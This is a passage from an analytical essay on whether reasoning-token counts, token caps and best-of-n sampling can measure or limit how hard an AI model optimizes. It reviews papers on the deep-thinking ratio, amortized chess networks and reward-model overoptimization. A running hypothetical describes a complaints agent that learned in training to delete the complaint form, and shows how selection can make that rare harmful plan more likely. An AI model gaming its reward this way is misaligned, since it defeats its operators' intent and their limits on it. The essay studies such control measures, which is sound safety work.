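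The average correlation barely changed with effort level. After a standard transformation, it was 0.570 at low effort, 0.567 at medium and 0.562 at high. Hu and Wang then used Bayes factors to compare how well two hypotheses predict the data: that the effort level changes the correlation, and that it doesn't. The three pairwise comparisons gave 0.41, 0.43 and 0.42. A value of 0.42 means that the data favour "no change" by about 2.4 to 1. By the usual convention, only a value below a third counts as even moderate evidence for "no change", so the result is inconclusive. Each comparison used only 12 pairs, from two models and six tasks.

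A more serious problem is that the setting barely changed the token counts. On arithmetic, the models wrote about as much at high effort as at low, and the differences on other tasks were modest. Hu and Wang state in their methods that a stable correlation would be uninformative in that case, but they still interpret the result as a finding about the setting. In their view, the setting acts as a ceiling, while training determines how the model divides its tokens among problems. That fits easy problems, where a ceiling would rarely matter. But a GPT-OSS effort level is only a line in the system message and enforces no cap, so "ceiling" describes only how the models behaved.

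Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, suspect that GPT-OSS-120B learned to be wordy and doesn't adjust its computation to the problem. Hu and Wang report that the team varied the model's effort level, saw almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks, and pointed to long traces for questions as trivial as 2 + 2. The team may well be right about easy tasks, but in the budget sweep by Twist and colleagues, taking tokens away lowered the accuracy of several models on harder ones.

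### The deep-thinking ratio

All of these studies count every token equally. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how late in each forward pass the prediction of the next token forms.

After each layer, the model holds a vector of numbers for the current position. Normally, only the last layer's vector goes through the final matrix that produces the token probabilities. Chen and colleagues apply the same matrix to the vectors from the earlier layers as well, which gives a provisional prediction at every layer. They then compare each provisional prediction p with the final one, q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence

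D = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

where H is the entropy of a distribution. D is 0 when the two predictions are identical, and it reaches a fixed maximum when they have nothing in common.

A token settles at the first layer where D is 0.5 or less. It counts as a deep-thinking token if that layer lies at least 85 percent of the way through the network. GPT-OSS-120B has 36 layers, so a token counts if it settles at layer 31 or later. The deep-thinking ratio is the fraction of generated tokens that are deep-thinking tokens.

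In an example that Chen and colleagues plot, words such as "and" often settle early, while the results that follow an equals sign settle late. The answer in this example is 13, and the token "13" settles late when it first appears, then gradually earlier as the model repeats it.

Researchers compared token count with the ratio of late-settling tokens to all tokens in a response, using 25 responses per question from eight model variants on four sets of mathematics and science questions. For each variant and question set, they sorted the responses into five groups by ratio, correlated the groups' ratios with their accuracy, and then did the same for token count. The average correlation with accuracy was 0.687 for the ratio and −0.594 for token count, meaning that accuracy usually rose with the share of late-settling tokens and fell with length.

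The ratio's advantage is smaller than it appears from these two numbers. Preferring short responses gives a correlation of 0.594, and self-certainty, a measure of the model's confidence, gives 0.605. Each correlation is also computed from five averaged points, which hide most of the variation between individual responses. Difficulty may explain part of the negative correlation for length. Berdoz and colleagues found a similar correlation, −0.576, between token count and the accuracy of claims in their puzzle traces, and attributed it to harder puzzles producing longer traces.

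The results at different effort levels are more informative about token counts than the average. For GPT-OSS-120B at low effort, longer responses were more accurate on three of the four question sets, with correlations from 0.50 to 0.87. At high effort, with the same weights, longer responses were less accurate on all four, with correlations from −0.76 to −0.97. We would expect this reversal if accuracy first rises with length and then falls. Whether a long trace is a good sign therefore depends on the effort setting.

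The ratio may not measure effort. An ordinary model runs every layer for every token, so it does about the same arithmetic whether the prediction settles early or late. Late settling shows only that the later layers were still changing that prediction. When a prediction settles early, the remaining layers may still do useful work, because later tokens can use their results through attention. A prediction also counts as settled at the first layer where it comes close to the final one, so one that comes close early, moves away and returns at the end is counted as settling early.

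The ratio measures the density of effort in a response, not the total amount, and two of Chen and colleagues' own results illustrate the difference. GPT-OSS-120B answers more accurately at high effort than at low effort, but its ratio is lower. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model spreads its work over more tokens at high effort, and they warn that the ratio may not be comparable across models or modes. The second result compares two responses to one geometry problem. The wrong response has 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9 percent, and the correct one has 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0 percent. The wrong response therefore contains about 3,850 deep-thinking tokens and the correct one about 710. If each deep-thinking token is a unit of effort, the wrong response took more than five times as much effort despite its lower ratio.

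The choice of distance also matters. For GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort on AIME 2025, a set of competition math problems, the ratio's correlation with accuracy was 0.87 with the Jensen–Shannon divergence and −0.70 with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Chen and colleagues attribute the Kullback–Leibler result to numerical instability and use Jensen–Shannon, partly because it correlates best with accuracy. This is a sensible way to choose a predictor of accuracy, but it can't validate a measure of effort, because a model can recall a correct answer without effort or work hard and still be wrong. The ratio's link to optimization is even weaker. A token may settle late because it is the result of a sum, and we can't tell from the ratio what the sum was for or how many plans the model considered.

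Chen and colleagues use the ratio as a predictor to choose among responses, in a method they call Think@n. The model begins 48 responses to a question. After 50 tokens of each, the software computes the ratio, keeps the 24 responses with the highest values and abandons the others. The model finishes those 24, and the method takes their most common answer. With GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort on AIME 2025, Think@n answered 94.7 percent of the problems correctly, using about 155,000 tokens per problem. A vote among all 48 responses got 92.7 percent right with about 308,000 tokens, and a vote among the longest half got 86.7 percent. On the other three question sets, Think@n equalled the full vote or beat it by less than a percentage point, again with about half the tokens.

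Abandoning half of the responses after 50 tokens saves about half of the tokens whichever half is dropped, so the ratio is useful only if it improves accuracy. The main comparison doesn't include a vote among 24 random responses, which would show how much the ratio improves it. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a gain of two percentage points is less than one problem. Think@n also does about as well when the ratio is computed over the first 50 tokens as over the whole response. It can't be selecting responses for the effort that went into them, because the model has done almost none of the work by then.

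### Using the count on a single model

For one model at one effort setting, on tasks like those in its training, the token count is a rough gauge of how hard a problem is for the model. A developer can use it for monitoring by logging the usual range for a type of task, screening out loops, and looking more closely at runs far above the range. Such a run may come from a difeficult problem, an unfamiliar one, repeated checking or an unusually wide search, and the developer has to read the trace to tell which. A run of normal length is not evidence that the model optimized only mildly, since a model can arrive at an extreme plan in a few tokens.

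Capping reasoning tokens is a less promising way to limit optimization. A cap on the flat part of the accuracy curve saves money but barely changes the model's success rate, and so barely changes its optimization power by that measure. To lower that power, the developer has to set the cap on the steep part, where the model also fails more often at its intended task. The steep part ends at different points for different models and tasks, so no single token limit will work for all of them. A model like OpenReason-7B, which did best on average with no trace at all, would become more effective under the strictest possible cap.

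## Larger models and longer training

A developer can get more work out of a fixed number of tokens by using a model that does more arithmetic per token, or one that needs fewer tokens because it learned good solutions in training. Multiplying the token count by the number of active parameters corrects for model size, but usage reports contain nothing that corrects for the effect of training.

### Four sizes of one model

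*OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) measures accuracy and token use together on 200 questions, half in mathematics and the rest in coding and science. It counts all completion tokens. The results, updated with models from 2026, include four sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3.5. The FLOPs in the table are twice the number of active parameters times the number of tokens, and exclude attention and the prompt.

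| Model | Active parameters | Average tokens | Approximate FLOPs per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 116,222 | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | 21.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 3 billion | 43,364 | 0.26 × 10¹⁵ | 46.0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 10 billion | 23,554 | 0.47 × 10¹⁵ | 53.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 17 billion | 26,178 | 0.89 × 10¹⁵ | 67.5% |

The number after the "A" in a model's name is the number of active parameters in billions. NVIDIA (2026) confirms this for the largest model, which has 397 billion parameters and uses 17 billion per token. Many of its layers contain 512 small networks called experts, and each token passes through 11 of them. The 9-billion-parameter model has no experts, according to Qwen's model card, so it uses essentially all of its weights for every token.

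The smallest model, with 9 billion parameters, wrote 4.4 times as many tokens as the largest but did only about 2.3 times as much arithmetic, because each of the largest model's tokens takes nearly twice as many operations. Including attention would raise the arithmetic ratio to about 2.8, given the published layer layouts and responses of average length. Neither ratio ranks the two models by the quality of their answers, since the smallest model did more work on both measures but got less than a third as many questions right.

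Token counts and FLOPs differ more sharply for the 35-billion and 397-billion-parameter models, ranking them in opposite order. The 35-billion model wrote 1.7 times as many tokens as the 397-billion model but did less than a third of the arithmetic. Among the three mixture-of-experts models, accuracy rises with FLOPs and not with tokens. However, three models are too few to establish a rule, and the larger ones can also store more of what they learned in training, which may contribute to their accuracy.

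Du and colleagues use the Qwen family to illustrate an "overthinking tax", where a small, cheap model can become expensive because it writes so much. Their cost estimates don't support this for the smallest and largest models. The 9-billion-parameter model uses more tokens and FLOPs than the 397-billion-parameter model, but the whole run would cost $3.50 with the smaller model and $12.30 with the larger one, because the larger model's price per token is about 16 times higher.

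The 9-billion-parameter model's count is also suspect, because many of its responses to the mathematics questions were probably loops like those Twist and colleagues found in programming traces. Du and colleagues always took the most probable next token, which makes results repeatable. Qwen recommends random sampling for this model and suggests a penalty on repeated tokens to reduce "endless repetitions". The model averaged 200,282 tokens on the mathematics questions and got 9 percent right, whereas Qwen reports 83 percent on a 2025 mathematics competition with different problems. The model's standard limit for input and output together is 262,144 tokens. If that limit applied, at least 65 percent of the responses must have exceeded 81,920 tokens, the longest output Qwen recommends for competition problems.

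The choice of questions also exaggerates the gaps. Du and colleagues kept questions that some models solved and others didn't, then picked the ones on which token use varied most. The comparison is therefore a poor estimate of how much more a small model usually writes, though it is good evidence that a model can do a lot of arithmetic without any benefit.

### Trading training for tokens

Training a model takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token of training data, compared with 2 for running it. A developer can move computation between the two. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated the exchange rates for several techniques. ("Inference" here means running a trained model.)

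Two of these techniques do not change the token count. A developer can train a smaller model on more data until it performs as well as a larger one. Under the scaling law that Villalobos and Atkinson used, about 16 times as much training computation can reduce the arithmetic per token by a factor of 5. A developer can also prune a model by deleting the weights closest to zero and retraining the rest. In the largest image models they examined, pruning removed about 90 percent of the weights and required about 5 times as much training. If a language model performed just as well after the same pruning, it could write the same number of tokens with about a tenth of the arithmetic per token.

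Other techniques do change the reasoning-token count. Villalobos and Atkinson expected that, on most language tasks, a model trained with a tenth of the computation could match the original by using 10 to 100 times as much inference. They also expected companies with many users to prefer more training and less inference, since training happens once but every request adds to the cost of inference.

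*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) tested the exchange on mathematics problems. A small model could revise its answers or search among partial solutions, while a model with about 14 times as many parameters answered once. To make the comparison fair, the researchers held total computation equal, including training. If the larger model has M times as many parameters, and both models train on P tokens, the small model can multiply the D tokens it would otherwise generate over its lifetime by

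M + 3 × (P / D) × (M − 1)

The second term is the training computation that the small model saved. With M = 14, the factor depends strongly on how many questions the models answer over their lifetimes. If lifetime use comes to 22 times the training data, the small model can generate about 16 times as many tokens per question as the large one for the same total computation. If lifetime use comes to only 0.16 times the training data, the factor is about 258.

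The small model generally did better on easy and medium questions and under light use. The larger model generally did better on the hardest questions and under heavy use. The paper concludes that the two kinds of computation are not exchangeable one to one. Therefore, no fixed conversion factor could make token counts comparable between a small model and a large one, because the right factor would depend on the difficulty of the question.

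More recent figures are similar in size. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares how many tokens models need to score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Models in one band of training computation needed 111,300 tokens, and models in a band with a tenth as much needed 1.6 million. The paper gives the gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but its token figures give a factor of about 14. If the weaker models also had about a third as many parameters, as a common recipe for scaling would imply, they would use only four or five times as much computation to answer the questions. Models in the two bands may also differ in age and training method, so training computation may not explain the whole difference.

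Training compute and reasoning tokens can replace each other only within limits. According to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, the exchange often works over a few orders of magnitude, with diminishing savings beyond that range. A developer can't eliminate all reasoning tokens through further training, but a 100-fold reduction is more than enough to make a token limit meaningless across models.

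### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge's post *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* offers a way to describe what happens to the search when training replaces tokens. A direct optimizer searches afresh for each problem. An amortized optimizer learns a mapping from problems to solutions and then applies it. For a problem x, a possible solution y and a score S,

direct: y = the solution with the highest S(x, y), found by searching

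amortized: y = f(x), where f was fitted in advance to many problems

"Amortized" is an accounting term for spreading a cost over time. The search, or whatever else produced the training examples, happens once, and every later use of f benefits from it. *Tutorial on Amortized Optimization* notes that amortized methods can solve problems many orders of magnitude faster than methods that start from scratch. The agent that knew a formula for the best of 1,024 plans was an amortized optimizer.

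Most real systems mix direct and amortised optimisation. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a later summary of the post, treats them as the ends of a spectrum, with people somewhere in between. A reasoning model also mixes them. It produces each token with a learned mapping, but over a long trace it can propose several approaches, compare them and drop the bad ones. A thinking-token count can reflect only that written search.

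Training can turn search that a model once wrote out into learned skill. Training on problems with checkable answers makes a model's successful attempts more likely, so an approach that first appeared late in a long trace can become the first one the model tries. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* proposes doing this deliberately, by training a model on the results of its own extra computation and repeating the process. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, distinguishes inference that a company runs for customers from inference that it runs as part of its own training. A customer's usage report covers only that customer's calls.

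This matters for mild optimization because the search in training might have found a bad plan. Suppose an agent trained on simulated complaint desks scored well whenever it deleted the complaint form, and the developer then deploys it with a tight token limit. The agent has already learned to delete the form, so it doesn't need to search for that plan, and the limit may remove only the checks that could have prevented the deletion.

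### Chess without search

Chess is useful for measuring how much search a network can absorb, because programmers can run the same network with and without search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to imitate the evaluations of Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, which examines many possible sequences of moves. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in every position from 10 million human games on the website Lichess, and produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. This would take a single processor about 8,864 days.

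Their largest network is a transformer, the same general design as a language model, with 270 million parameters and 16 layers. It takes a position and one candidate move as input and outputs a probability for each of 128 ranges of the chance of winning. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, and plays the move with the highest expected chance of winning. It doesn't search through the opponent's possible replies, and it writes no text, so its reasoning-token count is always zero.

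By the usual approximations, choosing one move takes about 1.3 × 10¹² operations. Training the network took about 5 × 10²¹ operations, enough to choose about four billion moves. Stockfish's own searches required additional computation.

The network reached a Lichess rating of 2895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons: people resign lost games that the network might have failed to finish, the ratings of people and programs may not be comparable, and programs may punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely. When the network's five best moves all appeared more than 99 percent certain to win and Stockfish's evaluation matched, Stockfish chose among them. Because this happened only in positions that were already winning, it can't account for most of the network's strength, but it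 does mean the games involved some search.

Memorization is an unlikely explanation. The network solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 chess puzzles, each requiring the whole correct sequence of moves, and only 1.33 percent of the starting positions were in its training data.

Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament that included two engines with networks trained by self-play, Google DeepMind's AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on the same approach. The table gives tournament ratings, which aren't comparable to Lichess ratings, with the share of puzzles solved in brackets.

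| Engine | One pass per position | One pass per legal move | Search with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on Stockfish | – | 2299 (95.4%) | – |
| AlphaZero | 1777 (56.1%) | 1992 (82.0%) | 2470 (95.6%) |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 (88.6%) | 2418 (95.9%) | 2858 (99.6%) |

Search still makes a given network much stronger. It adds 440 points to Leela's rating, so Leela with search would score about 93 percent in a match against the version that looks only one move ahead. But Leela without search is rated only 52 points below AlphaZero with 400 simulations, and would score about 43 percent against it. If each engine wrote one token for every position it evaluated, AlphaZero would write more than ten times as many tokens as Leela for roughly the same strength. The two engines also differ in network design and training data, so Leela's strength without search isn't due to longer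 training alone.

Some judgments may be easier to learn than to search for. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela team, shows a position in which their network finds the only drawing move and correctly rates the position as a draw. The defender can build a fortress, a set-up the stronger side can never break down. A chess engine that relies on search may have to look very far ahead to establish this, but a network can learn to recognise the pattern.

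These networks may still look ahead to some extent inside their layers. When Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed, performance generally improved up to about 16 layers. They note that a transformer might learn to carry out steps of a search from layer to layer. A token count would not include that search.

### Unfamiliar problems

One might reply that amortized skill works only on problems like those in training, because a learned mapping reflects past cases, while a search can evaluate options that nobody has tried. If so, models still solve new problems mostly through written search, and a token limit would still restrain a model in the situations where its behaviour is hardest to predict.

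Some evidence supports this. In *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, Marino, Piché and colleagues point out that networks that map directly to actions can perform poorly in control tasks. Villalobos and Atkinson studied Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board. They found that larger networks played better, but close to perfect play, size alone was not enough and the program had to search more.

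The chess network was trained on Stockfish labels that gave every forced win the same value of 100 percent, so it can't distinguish a win in three moves from a win in five. It sometimes switches between winning plans until the game ends in a draw. A short search would find the quickest win. Such gaps in what the training data teaches are likely to be more common on unfamiliar problems.

The chess network plays well even though nearly every game soon reaches a position that wasn't in its training data. But the test and training positions both come from games on Lichess, so the results don't settle how well the skill transfers to different kinds of positions.

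Results for language models suggest the opposite. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, extra search helped the small model only slightly on the hardest questions, where the larger model usually did better. The maze model that Palod, Stechly and colleagues trained also wrote out its full search, but it still failed on nearly all of the unfamiliar empty grids.

The difference is probably due to where the options come from. In chess and Hex, the rules determine every legal move and its exact result, so a search can reach moves that the network would never suggest. A language model that searches in text has to propose the options itself and often judge them too. If training hasn't enabled it to propose useful options for a problem, more tokens will mostly produce more bad ones. An agent that can run code or tests is closer to the chess case, because something outside the model checks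 its proposals.

A token limit probably restrains a language model most on moderately familiar problems, where its first idea is wrong but a later one would be right. The limit does little when the model has already learned a solution in training, including any harmful shortcut that training rewarded.

### Replacing the model behind a budget

A fixed token cap can restrict a new model much less than the one it replaces. On the questions that Du and colleagues used, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 28,582 tokens and got 84.5 percent right, while its successor, Opus 4.7, averaged 7,481 tokens and got 83.0 percent right. A cap of 10,000 tokens per answer would cut deeply into the older model's reasoning and much less into the newer one's.

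Outsiders can't tell how much of the drop in tokens reflects less work. Opus 4.7 might explore less, do more arithmetic per token, write more densely or rely on more training. The estimated price was the same for both models, about $25 per million tokens, but price is only weak evidence about computation.

Upgrading a model can also make a fixed token cap more restrictive. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B averaged 57,655 tokens, a third more than the Qwen3.5 model of the same size, but its accuracy was only 1.5 percentage points higher. The same cap would probably cut off more of the newer model's answers.

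Switching to another company's model can change the budget's effect even more. Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 at low effort both got 75 percent of the questions right, but Kimi averaged 42,243 tokens and GPT-5.5 only 1,603. A cap of 5,000 tokens would interrupt most of Kimi's longer reasoning, yet GPT-5.5 at medium effort averaged fewer tokens than that and got 86 percent right. But some of the counts for OpenAI's models need checking. GPT-5.4 averaged 4,646 tokens per mathematics question at low effort and 659 at high effort, which looks more like a counting error than a real difference.

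A careful developer would measure the accuracy curve again after each model replacement and choose the cap at which the new model succeeds about as often as the old one did. That cap will fall as models improve, and it may eventually reach zero. Once a new model's immediate answer is better than anything the old model could produce with its full budget, no limit on thinking tokens can lower the new model's success rate to the old one's. A budget in FLOPs would account for model size if the company published the number of active parameters, but it would still leave out the search done in training.

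## Parallel samples and selection

A token cap on each call doesn't limit the number of calls. The simplest way to use extra calls is best-of-n sampling. The developer draws n independent answers to the same prompt, has a selector score each one, and keeps the answer with the highest score. The selector might be a set of tests, another language model, or a reward model, which is trained to predict how people would rate an answer.

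Suppose each call is capped at 8,000 tokens and a developer sends the same hard problem 16 times. If every call reaches the cap, the model generates 128,000 tokens, but the developer keeps only one 8,000-token answer. The calls can run at the same time, so the wait is about as long as for one call. Parallel sampling also works without a reasoning trace, with the thinking block left empty.

### How far selection moves the answer

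The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between best-of-n answers and single answers shows how far selection has moved the model from its usual behaviour. To calculate it, give each possible answer a rank t between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's answers that score no higher. The rank of a single random answer is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n answers ranks below t only if all n do, which has probability tⁿ. Selection therefore makes an answer of rank t about n × tⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as it was before. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the answers that selection returns:

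KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln t) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The last step holds because ln t averages −1/n when t is the best of n random ranks. The result is in nats, and dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. The derivation treats ranks as a continuum, but a language model has a finite set of answers, each covering a small range of ranks. The formula is exact in the limit where every answer has negligible probability and no two answers tie. If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats. With 16 samples and no answer likelier than one in a million, the error is below 0.0005 nats.

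The bound can also be far too high. In an example from Beirami and colleagues, a model produces only two outputs, a good one and a bad one, with equal probability. Best-of-16 returns the good output in all but one of 65,536 cases, yet the divergence is just under 1 bit, a limit it can't exceed however many samples are drawn. The formula should be nearly exact when the selector gives distinct scores to full reasoning traces, because any particular long trace is very improbable. But if the selector only checks whether an answer passes a test, and half of the answers pass, the divergence again cannot exceed 1 bit.

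The table compares the bound with the total number of tokens, assuming 8,000 tokens per sample. The last column uses Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power, ranking answers by the selector's scores and taking a single answer from the same model as the baseline. Best-of-n averages (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)/ln 2 bits, and the column shows how much this exceeds the 1.4 bits that an answer chosen at random averages.

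| Samples | Total tokens | Upper bound on KL (bits) | Optimization power above a blind draw (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 32,000 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 128,000 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| 64 | 512,000 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| 256 | 2,048,000 | 6.6 | 7.4 |

Going from 16 samples to 256 takes sixteen times as many tokens but adds about 4 bits on either measure. Tokens grow in proportion to the number of samples, n, while selection pressure grows with the logarithm of n, so even a correct token total is a misleading measure of how much optimization took place. The chance of beating a single answer also levels off. Beirami and colleagues show that a best-of-n answer outscores a single one at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 94 percent for 16 samples and 99.6 percent for 256.

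Slow growth in bits can still be dangerous. Suppose the complaints agent proposes deleting the complaint form in one answer out of 1,000, and the selector picks the answer that leaves the fewest open complaints. The form disappears in 0.1 percent of cases with one sample, 1.6 percent with 16 and 23 percent with 256. Best-of-n does guarantee that no answer becomes more than n times as likely as it was, which is the same guarantee as a quantilizer with q = 1/n. For rare and harmful plans that the selector ranks highest, the risk therefore grows almost in proportion to the total number of tokens.

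As with a quantilizer, the guarantee weakens when the system selects repeatedly. Suppose a developer splits each 8,000-token answer into ten blocks, draws four versions of each block and keeps the best one before moving on. This takes 32,000 tokens, the same as drawing four complete answers. But selection now happens ten times, so the KL bound is 9.2 bits instead of 0.9, and a particular answer can become up to 4¹⁰, or about a million, times as likely. Choosing once among complete answers would require about 1,600 samples to reach the same KL bound. Selecting block by block requires judging unfinished answers, which is often difficult. Beirami and colleagues note that it can generally achieve a similar trade-off between reward and divergence with a tenth as many samples.

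KL divergence is not a universal measure of optimization either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights to raise its score. Reinforcement learning increased the divergence from the original model much more for a similar improvement. Some changes to a model increase the divergence without affecting the score, while a small, well-chosen change can alter its behaviour substantially. The paper therefore advises against using KL to compare the amount of optimization done by different methods.

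### What the selector contributes

Suppose a model solves a problem on 5 percent of its attempts. If a selector always recognizes a correct answer, the success rate with n independent samples is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or 56 percent for 16 samples. Choosing at random from the same samples uses just as many tokens but leaves the success rate at 5 percent.

Real selectors usually fall between these extremes. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) describe selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Drawing more samples makes the pool more likely to contain a correct answer, but it also adds wrong answers that the selector might score higher.

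In majority voting, the developer draws n answers and returns the most common one, so no scoring model is needed. Yano and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the error rate of a vote falls roughly exponentially with n when the correct answer is more likely than any single wrong answer. Voting can therefore make a model that is right 30 percent of the time very reliable if its errors are spread across many different answers. But if the model gives one wrong answer 40 percent of the time, adding votes makes that answer nearly certain to be returned.

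Voting and best-of-n also treat rare plans differently. A plan that appears in one in 1,000 samples almost never wins a vote among 256, but best-of-n returns it whenever it appears and scores highest. For the complaints agent, voting is the milder form of selection at about the same number of tokens, but it doesn't help if deleting the form is already the agent's most common plan.

Voting is harder when the output is not a single number or choice. Ou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *InfoOrgBench*, tested this on 150 tasks in which an agent has to sort scattered records, such as meeting notes and design proposals, into folders. A score from 0 to 100 measures how closely the folders match the original source's organization of the records. Ou and colleagues ran one system, GPT-5.6 Terra in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, three times with identical settings.

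The three runs averaged 64.4, 64.0 and 64.4, but results on individual tasks varied much more. On 37 percent of the tasks, the best and worst runs were more than 10 points apart, so choosing well among the runs could raise the score. The table shows the results of different ways of combining them, all using three times the tokens of a single run.

| Method | Average score | Change from a single run |
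|---|---|---|
| Keep the run closest to the other two | 64.1 | −0.2 |
| Group records wherever two of the three runs agree | 64.8 | +0.5 |
| Keep the best run, using the reference answer | 68.8 | +4.5 |

The last method is an upper bound, since a user who had the reference answer wouldn't need the agent. The vote's overall gain of half a point is about as large as the difference between identical runs. Its effect also varied by task, raising the score on meeting notes by about 2 points and lowering it on issue threads by about 1.

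A common mistake could explain the loss on issue threads. Across the systems that Ou and colleagues analysed, half of the outputs for these tasks left out a whole level of folders. If two of the three runs make this mistake, voting will probably keep it and discard the third run's better answer.

Running the same system once at high effort didn't help either. It used 12 percent more tokens and scored 1.0 point lower, a difference small enough to be chance. These results come from one system, and another system's runs might be easier to combine. But they show that tripling the tokens can produce almost no improvement even when the samples include better answers.

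### Overoptimization

If the selector is flawed, drawing more samples can also make the chosen answer worse. As n grows, the selector's score for the chosen answer keeps rising, but the answer's true quality may peak and then fall. This is called overoptimization or reward hacking, and the risk of it makes mild optimization attractive.

Gao and colleagues measured the effect in 2022, when collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores the gold scores. They then trained smaller reward models on its judgments, used these to select answers, and tracked the gold score of the answers selected. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

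R = d × (α − β × d)

where R is the change in the gold score, d is the square root of the KL divergence in nats, and α and β depend on the smaller reward model. The first term is the gain from selection, and the second is the loss from the selector's errors. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If the peak comes at 19 samples, for example, the formula predicts that the whole gain will be gone at about 8,000.

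Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Even 60,000 samples correspond to only about 14 bits of KL divergence. Larger reward models generally gave better gold scores. Making the answering model larger improved its answers, but the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose a new formula and report that it accounts for 97 to 99 percent of the variation in their experiments. Both papers used a large reward model in place of people, so neither measures human judgments directly.

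As the number of samples grows, true quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, according to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025). Yano and colleagues explain these patterns by the distribution of the selector's scores. With few samples, the result depends mostly on whether correct answers usually score higher than wrong ones. With many samples, only the highest scores matter, so the selector tends to pick from whichever group, correct or wrong, has the wider spread of scores.

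If both groups of scores follow bell curves, wrong answers have the wider spread, and correct answers have the higher average, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

n* = exp[(μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)]

where μc and μw are the average scores of correct and wrong answers, and σc and σw are their standard deviations. Suppose the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones. If the averages are 1.5 points apart, n* is about 90, but if they are 1 point apart, it is about 7. A small change in the selector can therefore turn 50 samples from a sensible number into a harmful one. The formula is a rough guide and doesn't give the exact peak.

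Yano and colleagues checked these conditions using six reward models and 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers' scores often varied more, a combination that makes accuracy rise and then fall. They also built a rule that estimates n* from the scores alone and stops sampling when it reaches that number. The rule improved accuracy and used fewer samples where overoptimization occurred, but stopping early brought no improvement where accuracy was still rising.

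*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) compares three selectors on answers from the same small model, Llama-3.2-3B. The first is a standard reward model. The second picks the most typical answer, regardless of reward. It measures typicality by how well a small network predicts the reward model's internal features for an answer. The network was trained on ordinary answers, so its predictions are worse for unusual ones. The third selector combines both scores. Each entry in the table gives the highest accuracy at any number of samples, followed by the accuracy at 512 samples.

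| Selector | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | Mixed reasoning (BigBench-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Typicality | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On BigBench-Hard with 512 samples, accuracy was 1.7 percent with the reward model and 22.1 percent with the typicality score, for the same number of answer tokens. Selecting by typicality beat the reward model on all three sets of questions. The answering model and the reward model were both small, so with stronger selectors accuracy may start to fall only at larger sample counts, or may fall less.

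Overoptimization against a flawed selector can also make physical actions less safe. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that turn images and instructions into robot movements, using selectors with deliberate errors. In one group of human-safety tasks, chosen because the effect was strong there, going from 30 samples to 75 reduced safe completions from 82 to 70 percent and raised safety violations from 10 to 18 percent. But with a perfect selector, more samples raised safe completions from 43.8 to 49.8 percent and reduced violations from 10.3 to 4.5 percent across all 60 test cases.

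### Products that run agents in parallel

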